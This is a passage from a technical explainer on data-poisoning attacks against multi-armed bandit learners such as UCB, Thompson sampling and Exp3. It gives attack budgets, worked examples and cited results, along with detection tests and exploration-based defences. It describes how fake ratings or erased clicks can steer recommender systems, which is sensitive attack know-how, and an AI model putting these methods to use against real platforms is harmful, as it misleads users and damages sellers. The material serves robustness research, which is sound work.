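On the two-article site, 3σ is 1.5. If the site has shown A once, a margin of 3 keeps the site from showing A again until about round 55, a margin of 4.5 until about round 8,100, and a margin of 6 until nearly round 9 million. In their work on fake accounts, Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this rule that allows for noise.

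### One large reduction is cheaper than many small ones

An adversary who wants the site to show A only N times in T rounds needs a margin of about 3σ√(log T / N). Each showing then costs A's lead over B plus the margin, so the total is about

N × lead + 3σ√(N log T)

Both terms grow with N, so the most efficient plan is one very large change the first time the site shows A. The table gives figures for 100,000 readers, which account for B's small bonus but not for chance variation in the clicks.

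| Showings of A | Margin below B | Total change to A's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.07 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 11 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 33 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 79 |
| 554 | 0.20 | 277 |

The first four rows need rewards that no reader can produce. Even a margin of 0.49 would put A's average at −0.29. If the site accepts only rewards of 0 and 1, the adversary cannot do better than the last row, where it erases every click on A.

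Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB uses a constant margin, Δ₀, which the adversary chooses. It leaves the first reward of each action unchanged, then keeps every non-target average at least 2β(N) + Δ₀ below the target's, where N is the number of times the learner has picked the target and β is the same allowance for luck as in their attack on epsilon-greedy. The learner then picks each non-target action at most 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) log T times. An adversary who knows T in advance can set Δ₀ in proportion to σ√log T, reducing the budget to order Kσ√log T. An adversary who doesn't know T must fix the margin without it, and the learner keeps returning to the other actions, about log T times in all. Jun and colleagues left open whether an adversary could avoid this.

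### A margin that grows with every choice

Zuo showed that it could, by making the margin grow exponentially. When the learner picks a non-target action for the N-th time, the adversary lowers the reward just enough to make this true:

action's recorded average ≤ target's average − 2β(target's picks) − 3σe^N

Suppose the site's first reader saw B and did not click, and the second reader sees A. With δ = 0.05, the allowance 2β(1) is 3.1 and 3σe is 4.1, so the adversary records a reward of −7.2 for A. Once B's average settles at 0.2, A's index will not catch up with B's until about round 37 billion.

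Random variation can use up the 2β allowance, so Zuo's guarantee relies only on the exponential term. Under this guarantee, the learner has picked each non-target action at most 0.5 × log log t times, rounded up, by round t. That limit is two for any run shorter than about 5 × 10²³ rounds. The margin also stays modest, because with so few picks e^N never exceeds about e√(log T). The total budget is therefore of order Kσ√(log T) plus the sum of the leads, up to log log factors, and the adversary need not know T.

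Thompson sampling is open to the same attack, even though its choices are random. In the version Zuo studies, each action's draw comes from a normal distribution centred on its recorded average, with variance 1/N. If the site has shown A once, A's average is 5 below B's, and B's average is well established, A's draw exceeds B's about once in 3.5 million rounds. Over 100,000 rounds, the site has about a 3 per cent chance of showing A again. Zuo's attack on this rule replaces 3σe^N with 4e^N and adds a constant to guard against lucky draws. This attack also needs a budget of order √log T.

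Zuo simulated both attacks with two actions, normally distributed rewards and a million rounds, and ran the older attack on UCB for comparison. In the runs below, the better action's mean reward was 1 higher than the target's.

| Noise σ | Older attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

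Under the new attacks, the agent picked the non-target action at most twice in any run. The figure of 15.9 is close to the size of a single reduction, which the formula puts at 15.4 if δ was 0.05: 1 for the lead, 8.2 for 3σe and 6.2 for 2β(1). The lead has little effect on the new attacks because it is added to only one or two reductions. With σ = 1, raising the lead from 0.1 to 2 increased the total reduction from 114.4 to 360.3 for the older attack, but only from 14.5 to 16.8 for the new one. Noise matters more for UCB than for Thompson sampling because UCB's bonus is proportional to σ and the spread of these normal draws is not.

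### Why the budget cannot grow more slowly

Zuo's lower bounds cover two actions with normally distributed rewards, a gap of Δ and a large enough T. If the adversary spends less than

Δ + 0.22σ√log T − 1

against UCB, then with probability 0.9 the learner picks the better action in more than one round in 26. Against Thompson sampling the threshold is Δ + 0.1√log T. An adversary who stays within it leaves the better action with more than a tenth of the rounds, with probability 0.81.

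The proof for UCB uses the last round in which the learner picks the target. The target has the higher index in that round, even though the learner has tried the better action only N times and the better action's bonus is large. The tampering must offset both the gap and the difference in bonuses, so it totals at least NΔ plus a multiple of σ√(N log T). The table of margins shows the same trade-off, and the total is again smallest at N = 1.

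For Thompson sampling, Zuo shows that if the budget is below the threshold, the learner still picks the better action with probability at least T^(−0.1) in each round, which adds up to at least T^0.8 picks by the middle of the run. The genuine rewards from these picks dilute the tampering almost completely, so in the second half the learner picks the better action with probability above 0.4.

These bounds determine the growth rate up to log log factors, but they give only a loose estimate of the budget for a particular run. For Δ = 1, σ = 1 and a million rounds, the thresholds are 0.8 and 1.4, far below the 15.9 and 19.7 that the attacks used.

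### Rewards that have to stay in range

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proves that an adversary cannot make UCB's regret linear with a budget that grows more slowly than log T. This result seems to contradict Zuo's but, unlike Zuo's, it assumes that both the genuine and the altered rewards lie between 0 and 1.

If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, two averages can differ by at most 1, while the bonus of a rarely tried action is larger than that. Rangi and colleagues use a bonus of √(8 log t / N), where t is the round and N is the number of times the action has been picked. They show that from some round onwards, UCB has picked every action at least log(t/2) times, whatever rewards it has received. With two actions, this holds from about round 13,000, and by round 100,000 the minimum is 11 picks. The bound is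 cautious, since even if every recorded reward were 0 for A and 1 for B, UCB would pick A about 87 times in 100,000 rounds.

After log(t/2) picks, a budget of C can shift an action's average reward by at most C / log(t/2). If C grows more slowly than log T, the shift shrinks to zero and UCB finds the best action. Rangi and colleagues also show that setting every non-target reward to 0 succeeds against UCB with an expected budget of order K log T / μ², where μ is the target's mean. The budget needed to steer UCB is therefore of order log T if rewards have to stay in range, which is compatible with the order √log T needed if the adversary can record any number.

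For the two-article site, the constants matter more than the growth rates. The smallest attack plan changes the rewards by a total of 5.4 when any number is allowed and 277 when only 0 and 1 are. By rejecting impossible values, the site can therefore make the required change about fifty times larger without increasing its regret. A similar calculation for Thompson sampling with normal draws gives roughly 275 showings of A and nearly 140 erased clicks.

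Range limits also change the comparison with epsilon-greedy. When nobody tampers, UCB shows B about 260 times, for a clean regret of about 78. The adversary has to erase more than three clicks for each click the site loses by exploring, compared with one for epsilon-greedy. UCB does better here because B's click rate is so low that the adversary can push A only slightly below it, so the site keeps trying A. If B's rate were 0.4, the adversary would need only about 75 erasures and clean regret would be about 190.

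At the other extreme, if readers clicked on B only 2 per cent of the time, an adversary who erased every click on A would still leave A with about 18,000 of the 100,000 showings. Zeng and colleagues tested such a case with film ratings in their later study of planted records. Their target was *Glitter*, which had 11 favourable ratings out of 669. When the attack only lowered the other films' ratings, and kept them within the valid range, UCB still chose those films in nearly half of the million rounds.

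The range limit also helps UCB recover. Suppose the adversary erases every click on A for 100,000 rounds and then stops. The site shows A again within about a thousand readers, and once a reader clicks on it, A's index rises and the site shows it more often. A needs about 370 uncorrupted showings to catch up with B and gets them within a few thousand readers. After the unbounded attack, which recorded a −7.2 for A, the site would not show A again until round 37 billion.

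Fake accounts can also switch off exploration if they submit ratings at the right time. Zeng and colleagues ran UCB on ten films for a million rounds and tried to make it choose the least popular one. Their attack waited until UCB had about 350 records of a rival film, then added enough of the lowest ratings to stop UCB from choosing that film for the rest of the run. UCB chose the target film in 99.68 per cent of rounds, compared with 0.02 per cent when they added the same number of fake ratings at random times. The attack worked equally well in batches of at most ten ratings, because each batch stopped UCB from choosing the rival film for long enough that the adversary could wait before adding the next.

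### An adversary who never sees the choices

Having to act first costs an adversary nothing against UCB, whose choices are predictable. Thompson sampling's random draw gives little protection either if the adversary acts early. Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed an attack that never uses the learner's choices. It has three phases:

1. The adversary sets the rewards of all actions to 0.
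2. The adversary sets the target's reward to 1 and keeps the others at 0.
3. The adversary stops.

The first phase is meant to make the learner collect many low rewards from the best action. If only the best action gave a reward of 0, the learner would soon drop it, and the action would keep a large exploration bonus because it had few records. When every action gives a reward of 0, the learner spreads its choices evenly. The second phase then raises the target action's average reward.

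Xu and colleagues tested the attack on UCB and Thompson sampling over 50,000 rounds, with a mean reward of 0.9 for the better action and 0.8 for the target. Against each learner, they tampered with 34 rounds in the first phase and 66 in the second, after which it almost never picked the better action. These counts fit the bonus in their version of UCB, √(log T / N). The first phase gives each action about 17 rewards of 0, which leaves the better action with an index of 0.80, equal to the target's mean. Another 66 rewards of 1 raise the target's average to just under 0.80.

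Each tampered round adds at most 1 to the budget, so the whole attack needs a budget of at most 100. An action-blind adversary who lowered the better action's reward to 0 in every round would need about 45,000. On the two-article site, where UCB has a larger bonus and B a lower mean, the three-phase plan would take about 1,250 rounds and a budget of about 800, ignoring noise. That budget is roughly three times what an adversary would need if it knew which article the site was showing.

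Xu and colleagues prove that the number of tampered rounds is of order K log T / μ² for both UCB and Thompson sampling. The adversary must know the learning rule, and must either know the target's mean or estimate it from the genuine rewards during the first phase. The attack weakens as the target's mean approaches 0.

### Sellers who can change only their own ratings

All these attacks lower the best action's rewards at some point. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) studies a setting where attackers cannot do this. Each action has an owner, such as a restaurant on a review site, who wants the learner to pick it as often as possible. The owner of action i can alter only that action's rewards, by at most B_i in total, for example by giving some customers a discount.

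Under these conditions UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy all hold up well. Their regret is at most of order B or K log T, whichever is larger, where B is the sum of the owners' budgets. For UCB, the expected number of times the learner picks a suboptimal action i with gap Δ_i is at most

max( 3B_i/Δ_i , 81σ² log T/Δ_i² ) + 3

If the writer of article B can add 1,000 clicks, B could get up to about 10,000 of the 100,000 showings, though a direct calculation puts the number nearer 4,200. An adversary who erases 277 clicks on A gets B more than 99,000 showings.

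The large difference comes from the data the learner collects afterwards. When an owner inflates B, the site shows B more often, and the genuine click data it collects pulls B's average back down. But the site stops showing A after an adversary suppresses A, so it collects no data that could correct the error.

Feng and colleagues also found that, under UCB, each owner's best plan is to spend its whole budget the first time the learner picks its action, whatever the other owners do. This holds even though early picks also use up the action's bonus. If rewards have an upper limit, the owner raises each reward to the limit until the budget runs out. When all owners follow this plan, regret grows in proportion to B, so the guarantee is close to the best possible. They could not determine the owners' best plan for Thompson sampling or epsilon-greedy.

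In simulations of three actions with means of 5, 8 and 10 over 10,000 rounds, regret rose roughly linearly with the budget for all three rules, and Thompson sampling had the lowest regret. Giving the best action's owner a budget as well made little difference.

The guarantee also covers a single adversary, even one who lowers rewards, as long as the adversary cannot change the best action's rewards. That is a strong condition for a real market, where a restaurant that can buy good reviews for itself can usually buy bad ones for a competitor. Click fraud against a rival's ad also breaks the condition.

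### Detection and the price of stealth

A learner can also check its records for signs of tampering. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* proposes a test of homogeneity, which checks whether all of an action's rewards could have come from one distribution. After an action's nth reward, the learner notes the interval that reaches β(n) either side of the action's recorded average. If no single value lies in all of the action's intervals, the learner raises an alarm. Without tampering, the probability of any alarm during the whole run is at most δ.

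The test limits how far an adversary can shift an action's average reward when the early rewards are uncorrupted. Suppose there are ten actions, σ is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, so that β(1) is 0.36. If the best action's first reward is 1.0, its first interval runs from 0.64 to 1.36, and the adversary cannot keep the action's average below 0.64 over many rounds without being detected. If the target action's mean is 0.5, the best action will still look better than the target. Wang, Wang and Wang prove that an undetected attack on UCB or epsilon-greedy almost certainly fails in such a case.

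If the target's mean is 0.8, the adversary has a margin of 0.16. Wang, Wang and Wang give an attack that stays within the intervals. It leaves the first reward unchanged, when the adversary has no other reward to compare it with, and then holds that action's average at the lowest value the test permits. It subtracts a fixed amount from the rewards of each of the other non-target actions, so that they still look like draws from one distribution. Against UCB, the attack needs a budget of order (σ²/m²) log T for a margin of m and a fixed number of actions. In the example, the learner would pick the best action about 32 times in 10,000 rounds. Stealth therefore increases the budget the adversary needs by capping the margin, as a range limit does. Against epsilon-greedy, the budget is more sensitive to the margin, with a factor of σ⁴/m⁴.

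In their simulations with 10 and 30 actions and σ = 0.1, the test usually detected the attack of Jun and colleagues, and did so early, but it never detected the stealthy attack. They did not study what a learner should do after an alarm, though they suggest it could restart its estimates.

The test cannot catch tampering that stays constant from the first observation. An adversary who erases every click on A, including the first, leaves a record of identical zeros, so all the intervals agree. On the two-article site, the test would also miss tampering that began later, because β(1) is 1.56, more than the whole range from 0 to 1. It would miss Zuo's attack too if the site showed A only once, because there would be only one interval, but a simple range check would catch that attack immediately.

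## Exp3 and every other low-regret learner: better regret makes steering cheaper

UCB and Thompson sampling assume that each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution, so it is not surprising that tampering misleads them. But Exp3's regret guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses all the rewards before the first round. Regret here means how much less the learner earns than it would have earned by always choosing the single best action for that reward sequence.

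An action-aware adversary can still steer Exp3. The proof uses only Exp3's regret guarantee, so it also applies to every other low-regret learner.

### Turning Exp3's guarantee against it

Ma and Zhou's *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* uses losses, defined as 1 minus the reward. The attack leaves the target's loss unchanged and raises the loss of every other action to 1, the maximum. On the two-article site, this means erasing every click on A. The adversary doesn't need to know the click rates or the learning rule.

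The learner then receives the same losses as in an untampered environment where every action except the target always has a loss of 1, so Exp3's regret guarantee holds for that environment.

Suppose that the target's loss never exceeds 1 − ρ and that the learner's regret is at most M × T^α, where M is a constant that depends on the learner. In the altered environment the target is the best action, and every choice of another action adds at least ρ to the regret. So

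ρ × (number of non-target choices) ≤ M × T^α

and the learner makes at most M × T^α / ρ non-target choices on average. The adversary changes a loss by at most 1 each time, so its average budget is also at most M × T^α / ρ. The smaller α is, the fewer choices escape the adversary and the less tampering it needs. Ma and Zhou remark that their attack becomes both more effective and cheaper as the learner's regret rate improves.

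For Exp3, α is 1/2. The standard guarantee is

regret ≤ (log K)/η + ηTK/2

where η is the learning rate, which sets how sharply a loss reduces an action's weight. With two articles and 100,000 readers, the best choice of η is about 0.0026, and the guarantee is 527. B's loss is 1 whenever a reader does not click, but its average loss is 0.8, and for a calculation of averages that gives ρ = 0.2. The site therefore shows A at most 527/0.2 = 2,633 times, and the adversary erases at most 1,316 clicks on average. B gets more than 97 per cent of the showings.

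Ma and Zhou tested the attack on Exp3 with two actions, one with a constant loss of 0 and the target with a constant loss of 0.5. They averaged ten runs for each run length.

| Rounds | Target's share under attack | Total change to losses | Change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.5% | 185 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 872 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 96.3% | 3,670 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 0.01 |

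Without the attack, the learner chose the target 1.5 per cent of the time in the longest runs. The attack budget grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in T. This is somewhat faster than √T growth, which would give a factor of 3.2, but the observed factor was still falling at the longest runs.

### How fast Exp3 can abandon an action

Exp3 does have some protection, because an action's probability can fall only so fast. Suppose the learner picks A with probability p and records a loss of ℓ. Exp3 multiplies A's weight by exp(−ηℓ/p), so A's new probability is at least

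p × exp(−ηℓ/p) ≥ p − ηℓ

When the learner picks B, A's probability cannot fall. Each unit of loss recorded for A therefore lowers A's probability by at most η. That probability starts at 1/2, so bringing it close to zero takes a recorded loss of about 1/(2η), which is 190 on this site. If every reader shown A clicked on it, the adversary would have to supply all of that loss.

Ma and Zhou use an averaged version of this inequality to prove a lower bound on the attack budget. Any attack that steers every learner with regret of order T^α needs a budget of order T^α against at least one of them. The learner in their proof is Exp3 with η proportional to T^(−α). Their attack is therefore optimal, up to a constant, among attacks that have to work without knowledge of the learner's rule. An attack designed for one rule can need a far smaller budget, as the attacks on UCB do.

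Lowering η makes Exp3 harder to steer but raises its guaranteed regret. The next table gives the figures for the two-article site.

| Learning rate η | Guaranteed regret | Most showings of A under attack | Most clicks to erase | Least recorded loss that removes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 527 | 2,633 | 1,316 | 190 |
| 0.001 | 793 | 3,966 | 1,983 | 500 |
| 0.0002 | 3,486 | 17,429 | 8,714 | 2,500 |

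Exp3's random draw is meant to protect it from adversaries, but it gives an action-aware adversary an extra advantage. Exp3 divides each loss by the probability of the action, so changing the loss of an action with probability p by 1 changes that action's estimated total by 1/p. With η at 0.0026, erasing one click cuts A's weight by 23 per cent when A's probability is 1 per cent, and by 93 per cent when it is 0.1 per cent.

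Di and Gu explain why an action-blind adversary gains nothing from the large factor. It applies only in the rare rounds when the learner draws the action, so its size and the rarity of those rounds cancel on average. But an action-aware adversary can save its whole budget for those rounds.

### Targets that never pay

The proof fails if ρ is 0, that is, if the target already has the maximum loss, because raising the other losses to 1 would only produce a tie. If nobody ever clicked on B, for example, the adversary would have to add clicks to B in nearly every round.

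Suppose the adversary adds clicks to give B a click rate of m. Exp3 then shows A at most 527/m times, so the adversary erases up to 0.5 × 527/m clicks on A and adds up to 100,000 × m clicks to B. A larger m means fewer erased clicks but more added ones. The best compromise is to add a click for about one in twenty readers shown B. B then gets roughly 90 per cent of the showings, and the adversary makes a little under 10,000 changes, compared with 1,316 when B has a genuine click rate of 0.2. For regret of order √T, the same calculation gives a number of changes of order T^(3/4).

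Ma and Zhou let the margin shrink over time, so that the adversary need not know T, although it does need to know α. In round t they hold the target's loss at or below

1 − t^(α + ε − 1)

where the adversary chooses ε. The budget grows most slowly when ε = (1 − α)/2, and it is then of order T^((1 + α)/2). They tested this attack on a target with a loss of 1 in every round, against an alternative with a loss of 0. Over a million rounds, Exp3 picked the target 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent without an attack. The budget was 114,000, about eight times what the simpler attack needed for the easier target. Whether any attack can do better in these hard cases is an open problem, since the lower bound is only of order T^α.

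An adversary who does not know which case it faces loses little by using the general attack. On the easier target, the general attack matched the simpler one almost exactly in budget and success.

### Low regret does not rule out steering

A regret bound prevents steering only if the target action is clearly worse than the best action, and Exp3's setting allows the gap between them to shrink as T grows.

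Ma and Zhou give an example with two actions, one with a loss of 1 − 1/√T in every round and the other with a loss of 1. A learner that picks the worse action every round has a regret of only √T, which Exp3's guarantee allows. On the two-article site, if A's click rate were only 0.003 higher than B's, showing B to all 100,000 readers would lose 300 clicks, well within the guarantee of 527. In the extreme case, two products are equally popular and the seller of one wants the site to show only that one. If it did, the other seller would lose every display even though the site lost no clicks.

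So a defence that restores low regret may not help the person whose product disappears. Ma and Zhou leave open how to defend against an adversary who wants to promote a target rather than cause regret.

### Two sites that look the same to the learner

The argument against Exp3 works for ordinary bandits with fixed click rates as well as for losses that an adversary chooses in advance. To the learner, a site where an adversary erases every click on A looks exactly like a clean site where nobody ever clicks on A. Suppose the learner's clean regret is at most R on every two-article site. On the clean site, each showing of A adds 0.2 to the learner's regret, so the learner shows A at most R/0.2 = 5R times on average, and it does the same on the tampered site. The adversary therefore erases at most 2.5R clicks on average. But A is actually the better article on the tampered site, so the learner's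 regret there is at least 0.3 × (T − 5R), which is linear in T if R grows more slowly than T.

That budget is an average, but an adversary may have a strict limit. The number of clicks it needs to erase averages at most 2.5R, so that number exceeds 5R with probability at most one half. An adversary who stops after erasing 5R clicks therefore completes the attack at least half the time, and the learner's expected regret is at least 0.15T − 1.5R. For Exp3 on this site, an adversary limited to erasing 2,633 clicks can cause the learner an expected regret of at least about 14,200.

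The ratio of 2.5 connects all the rules so far. The table shows what happens to each rule with 100,000 readers when the adversary erases every click on A.

| Rule | Showings of A | Regret on the clean site | Clicks the adversary erases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, 10/t | 51 | 10 | 25 |
| Thompson sampling, normal draws | 275 | 55 | 138 |
| UCB | 554 | 111 | 277 |
| Epsilon-greedy, t^(−1/3) | 1,615 | 323 | 808 |
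| Exp3, upper limits | 2,633 | 527 | 1,316 |
| Other article 5% of the time | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The rules explore in very different ways, but under this attack only the number of times they try A matters. That number determines both how much the clean site loses to exploration and how much the adversary has to tamper.

This result depends on the assumption that regret is low on every clean site. A rule that always shows A has no regret on the usual two-article site, and no adversary can steer it. But it fails the assumption, because it would lose 20,000 clicks on the site where nobody clicks on A. A learner is open to this attack because it would do well if A really were unpopular.

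### More actions, and adversaries who know less

He and colleagues extend the proof to d actions, and having more actions helps the adversary. In their clean problem, one action always pays 1/4 and the other d − 1 always pay 1/8. A learner with regret R picks the others at most 8R times in total, so there is at least one that it picks at most 8R/(d − 1) times on average. With probability at least one half, the learner picks that action at most 16R/(d − 1) times.

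In the tampered problem, that neglected action has a reward of 3/8, the highest of any action. Whenever the learner picks it, the adversary lowers the reward by 1/4, to 1/8, so a total budget of about 4R/(d − 1) is enough. For a clean regret of R = 500, that budget is 2,000 with two actions and 200 with eleven. In linear bandits, the lowest possible clean regret is of order d√T, so d cancels and the breaking budget is of order √T.

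Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, had already reached the same conclusion from the adversary's side. They designed an attack that requires no knowledge of the learning rule or the mean rewards. The adversary keeps its own record of the genuine rewards. Whenever the learner picks a non-target action, the adversary subtracts

(action's genuine average − target's genuine average) + β(action's picks) + β(target's picks)

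or nothing if this is negative. Here β is the same allowance for luck as in the attacks on epsilon-greedy and UCB. With high probability, the subtraction is at least as large as the action's true lead.

On the two-article site, suppose that B has had 10,000 showings and that both articles' averages match their true click rates. The adversary subtracts 0.73 at A's fortieth showing and 0.43 at its thousandth, although A's lead is only 0.3. It therefore subtracts more than it needs to early on, and it also has to record rewards below zero.

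Liu and Shroff prove that this attack steers any learner with regret of order log T using a budget of order log T. In their simulations with two actions and 100,000 rounds, it needed a slightly larger budget than the attack by Jun and colleagues against epsilon-greedy, and a much larger one than their attack against UCB. Jun and colleagues designed each of their attacks for a specific learning rule. An adversary who doesn't know the rule can still steer the learner, but needs a larger budget.

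An adversary may want a stronger guarantee than an average budget or an even chance of success. *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020) proves a version that holds with high probability. It covers any learner, including Exp3, that does not know about the attack and has regret of order √T on every two-action problem. For any small ε, an adversary with a budget of order T^(1/2 + 2ε) can raise the regret to at least order T^(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, the budget is of order T^0.6 and the regret is at least of order T^0.95.

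### What a learner can guarantee when it does not know the budget

Wang and colleagues state the general result that if a learner has regret R without tampering, an adversary with a budget of order R can make its regret linear in T. This limits what anyone can prove about a learner that doesn't know C.

Suppose someone claims that a learner's regret is at most of order

T^α + C^β

for every C. With C = 0, clean regret is of order T^α, so an adversary with C = T^α can force regret of order T. But the claimed bound for that C is T^α + T^(αβ), which is smaller than T unless αβ is at least 1. So β has to be at least 1/α. If the claimed bound is a product, T^α × C^β, the same step gives β ≥ 1/α − 1.

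| Clean regret | Budget T^α for T = 100,000 | Best possible sum | Best possible product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(1/2) | 316 | T^(1/2) + C^2 | T^(1/2) × C |
| T^(2/3) | 2,154 | T^(2/3) + C^1.5 | T^(2/3) × C^0.5 |
| T^(3/4) | 5,623 | T^(3/4) + C^1.33 | T^(3/4) × C^0.33 |
| T^0.9 | 31,623 | T^0.9 + C^1.11 | T^0.9 × C^0.11 |

The second column omits constants, so it shows how the breaking budget changes between rows rather than how much tampering a particular learner can withstand. A learner with the lowest clean regret, √T, must incur a penalty that grows with the square of the tampering. Allowing more clean regret lowers that exponent from 2 toward 1, so the learner can withstand larger budgets.

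UCB is even more vulnerable because its regret is only of order log T when the gaps are fixed. Wang and colleagues point out that no learner can guarantee regret of a power of log T plus a power of C, however large the power of C. With a budget C of order log T, an adversary could already force linear regret, but the bound would still be a power of log T.

He and colleagues show that a learner can roughly reach these limits. For every level of clean regret R between d√T and T, one version of their rule has clean regret of about R, and its regret stays at about R for budgets up to about R/d. By their lower bound, no rule with the same clean regret can withstand a budget of a higher order.

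### Where the theorem stops

Exp3 is much harder to steer when the adversary has to commit before the learner draws its action. Suppose the adversary fixes all its changes in advance, and the largest changes in each round add up to at most C. Exp3's regret on the altered rewards is at most 527. The changes can shift the learner's total and the best action's total by at most C each, so the regret on the genuine rewards is at most 527 + 2C. With a budget of 1,316, this bound is about 3,160. An action-aware adversary with the same average budget causes a regret of more than 29,000.

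The difference comes entirely from which changes count against the budget. The action-aware adversary uses its budget only in the rounds when the site shows A, while an action-blind one would have to use it on all 50,000 or so clicks.

Even when they don't know C, learners can therefore do much better against action-blind adversaries. Wang and colleagues cite rules whose regret is of order (log T)² plus a term proportional to C. These rules rely on random choices, which is why they fail against an adversary who acts after the draw. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a bound of order d√T + d^(3/2) × C for linear problems where the available actions change each round.

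However, real adversaries may often be action-aware, because logs record which action the learner picked. Liu and Shroff also study a learner that collects data all day and updates at night, so the adversary has time to edit the whole log. They find the smallest edit that makes the target the likely next choice, assuming the adversary knows the learner's rule. In 1,000 simulated attacks per rule, on logs of 1,000 rounds with five actions, every edit succeeded. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, the changes were less than 10 per cent of the original rewards for epsilon-greedy, 5 per cent for Thompson sampling and 2 per cent for UCB.

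The argument also changes if the site knows the adversary's budget. Suppose the adversary can erase at most 1,000 clicks. After n showings of A without a click, A's true click rate could still be about 1,000/n, so the site should not rule A out until it has shown A about 5,000 times. By then the adversary has run out of erasures. But if nobody ever clicked on A, even without the adversary, the site loses 1,000 clicks over those 5,000 showings. Resisting the adversary this way therefore raises the site's clean regret to about C.

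*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) makes a similar point about a wider class of problems, where the noise can vary between rounds. A learner can safely overestimate C, though its regret bound may grow. Without any upper limit on C, it cannot keep the same bound against an adversary who sees its actions.

The proof fails if the site has trusted data, because the clean and tampered sites no longer produce the same records. If the site could confirm some clicks through a channel the adversary does not control, ten confirmed showings of A on the tampered site would reveal at least one click with probability above 99.9 per cent, whereas on the clean site they would never reveal any. Rangi and colleagues base a defence on verifying a limited number of rewards in this way. A cautious adversary could leave some clicks on A, and the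 site would then need more checks to notice the difference.

Prior knowledge can have the same effect. If the designers know the rewards of different actions are related, the adversary may be unable to construct a believable site on which the target is best. Suppose an article's click rate is a weighted sum of its features, and article C's features are halfway between those of A and B. C's rate is then the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. The proof by He and colleagues avoids this problem by using actions whose rewards are unrelated.

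*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) finds a similar limit in linear Markov decision processes, where an agent makes a series of choices and its rewards are weighted sums of known features. The paper gives an optimisation problem whose optimal value is the largest margin by which an adversary can make the target behaviour beat the alternatives. If that value is negative, no adversary whose budget grows more slowly than T can steer LSVI-UCB, a low-regret algorithm that adds exploration bonuses as UCB does.

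None of these exceptions applies to an ordinary bandit with unrelated actions, an unknown budget and an action-aware adversary. In that setting, the learner can raise the budget the adversary needs to a fixed share of T only by accepting clean regret that is also a fixed share of T. The rule that shows the other article 5 per cent of the time does this.

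## Rules that never stop exploring: buying resilience with a fixed share of choices

An adversary can steer a learner that has low clean regret with little tampering, so a designer may accept higher clean regret to make steering harder. Zuo proposes two rules that keep trying every action for as long as they run. Neither requires knowledge of the adversary's budget. Both assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, before and after tampering.

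### The smoothed rule and the softmax rule

The smoothed rule gives every non-greedy action the same fixed probability ρ, and the greedy action the rest:

probability of a non-greedy action = ρ

probability of the greedy action = 1 − (K − 1)ρ

The designer chooses ε, the share of reward the learner may lose in the long run, and sets ρ = ε/K. With two articles and ε = 0.1, ρ is 0.05, which gives the simple learner that shows the other article 5 per cent of the time. The name comes from smoothed analysis, which measures how well an algorithm performs when a little random noise is added to a worst-case input.

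The softmax rule, or quantal response, makes the probabilities depend on the estimates. It divides each action's recorded average by the highest recorded average to get a relative estimate ψ between 0 and 1, and then draws an action with

probability of action a = exp(λψ_a) / (sum of exp(λψ_b) over all actions b)

where λ = 2 ln K / ε. The parameter λ sets how sharply the rule favours the leader. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches greedy choice. Behavioural economists use the same formula to describe people who pick better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes.

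On the two-article site with ε = 0.1, λ is about 13.9. Without tampering, B's relative estimate is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the softmax rule shows B to only about one reader in 4,100.

### Why the false data wash out

For both rules, Zuo proves a competitive ratio of 1 − ε against any budget that grows more slowly than T, and the designer can make ε as small as they like. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 1/T once T is large enough.

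The proof for the smoothed rule starts from the forced choices. Every action has probability at least ρ in every round, so after t rounds the learner has almost certainly picked each action at least ρt/2 times. A budget of C can shift an average over that many picks by at most 2C/(ρt), which shrinks as t grows. For an action with gap Δ, the proof waits until t exceeds all three of these:

- 10 log(K/δ) / ρ, to allow for bad luck in the draws
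- 16C / (ρΔ), to dilute the tampering
- 20 log(T/δ) / (ρΔ²), to average out the noise in the rewards

From then on, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the action's recorded average is at least Δ/2 below the best action's. The greedy choice is then the best action, so the learner loses reward only when it randomly picks another action. Such picks make up (K − 1)ρ of its choices, which is less than ε.

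The softmax rule also keeps every action's probability at or above 1/(Ke^λ), because relative estimates cannot differ by more than 1. The same dilution argument applies with this bound in place of ρ. Once the estimates are accurate, the average loss from a softmax draw is at most a fraction (ln K)/λ of the best action's reward, which is ε/2 here. The detailed proofs use more conservative values, ρ = ε/(2K) and λ = 2K/ε.

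The second threshold for "large enough" is more than a million rounds on the two-article site when ρ = 0.05 and C = 1,000. That figure is conservative, but its factor of 1/ρ is not an artifact of the analysis, and that factor determines how much damage an adversary does in a run of ordinary length.

### The best exploration rate for a known attack

Zuo simulated both rules with the two-article site's mean rewards of 0.5 and 0.2 and its 100,000 rounds. The adversary had a budget of 1,000. Whenever the learner picked the better action and received a reward of 1, the adversary changed that reward to 0, until the budget ran out. Under both rules, more exploration (a larger ρ or a smaller λ) helped the learner find the better action sooner but reduced its reward in the long run.

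The simple learner's calculation of averages also applies to the smoothed rule, for any ρ. A needs C/0.3 showings, or about 3,333, to catch up with B. While B leads, the site shows A in a fraction ρ of rounds, so A looks worse for about 3,333/ρ rounds.

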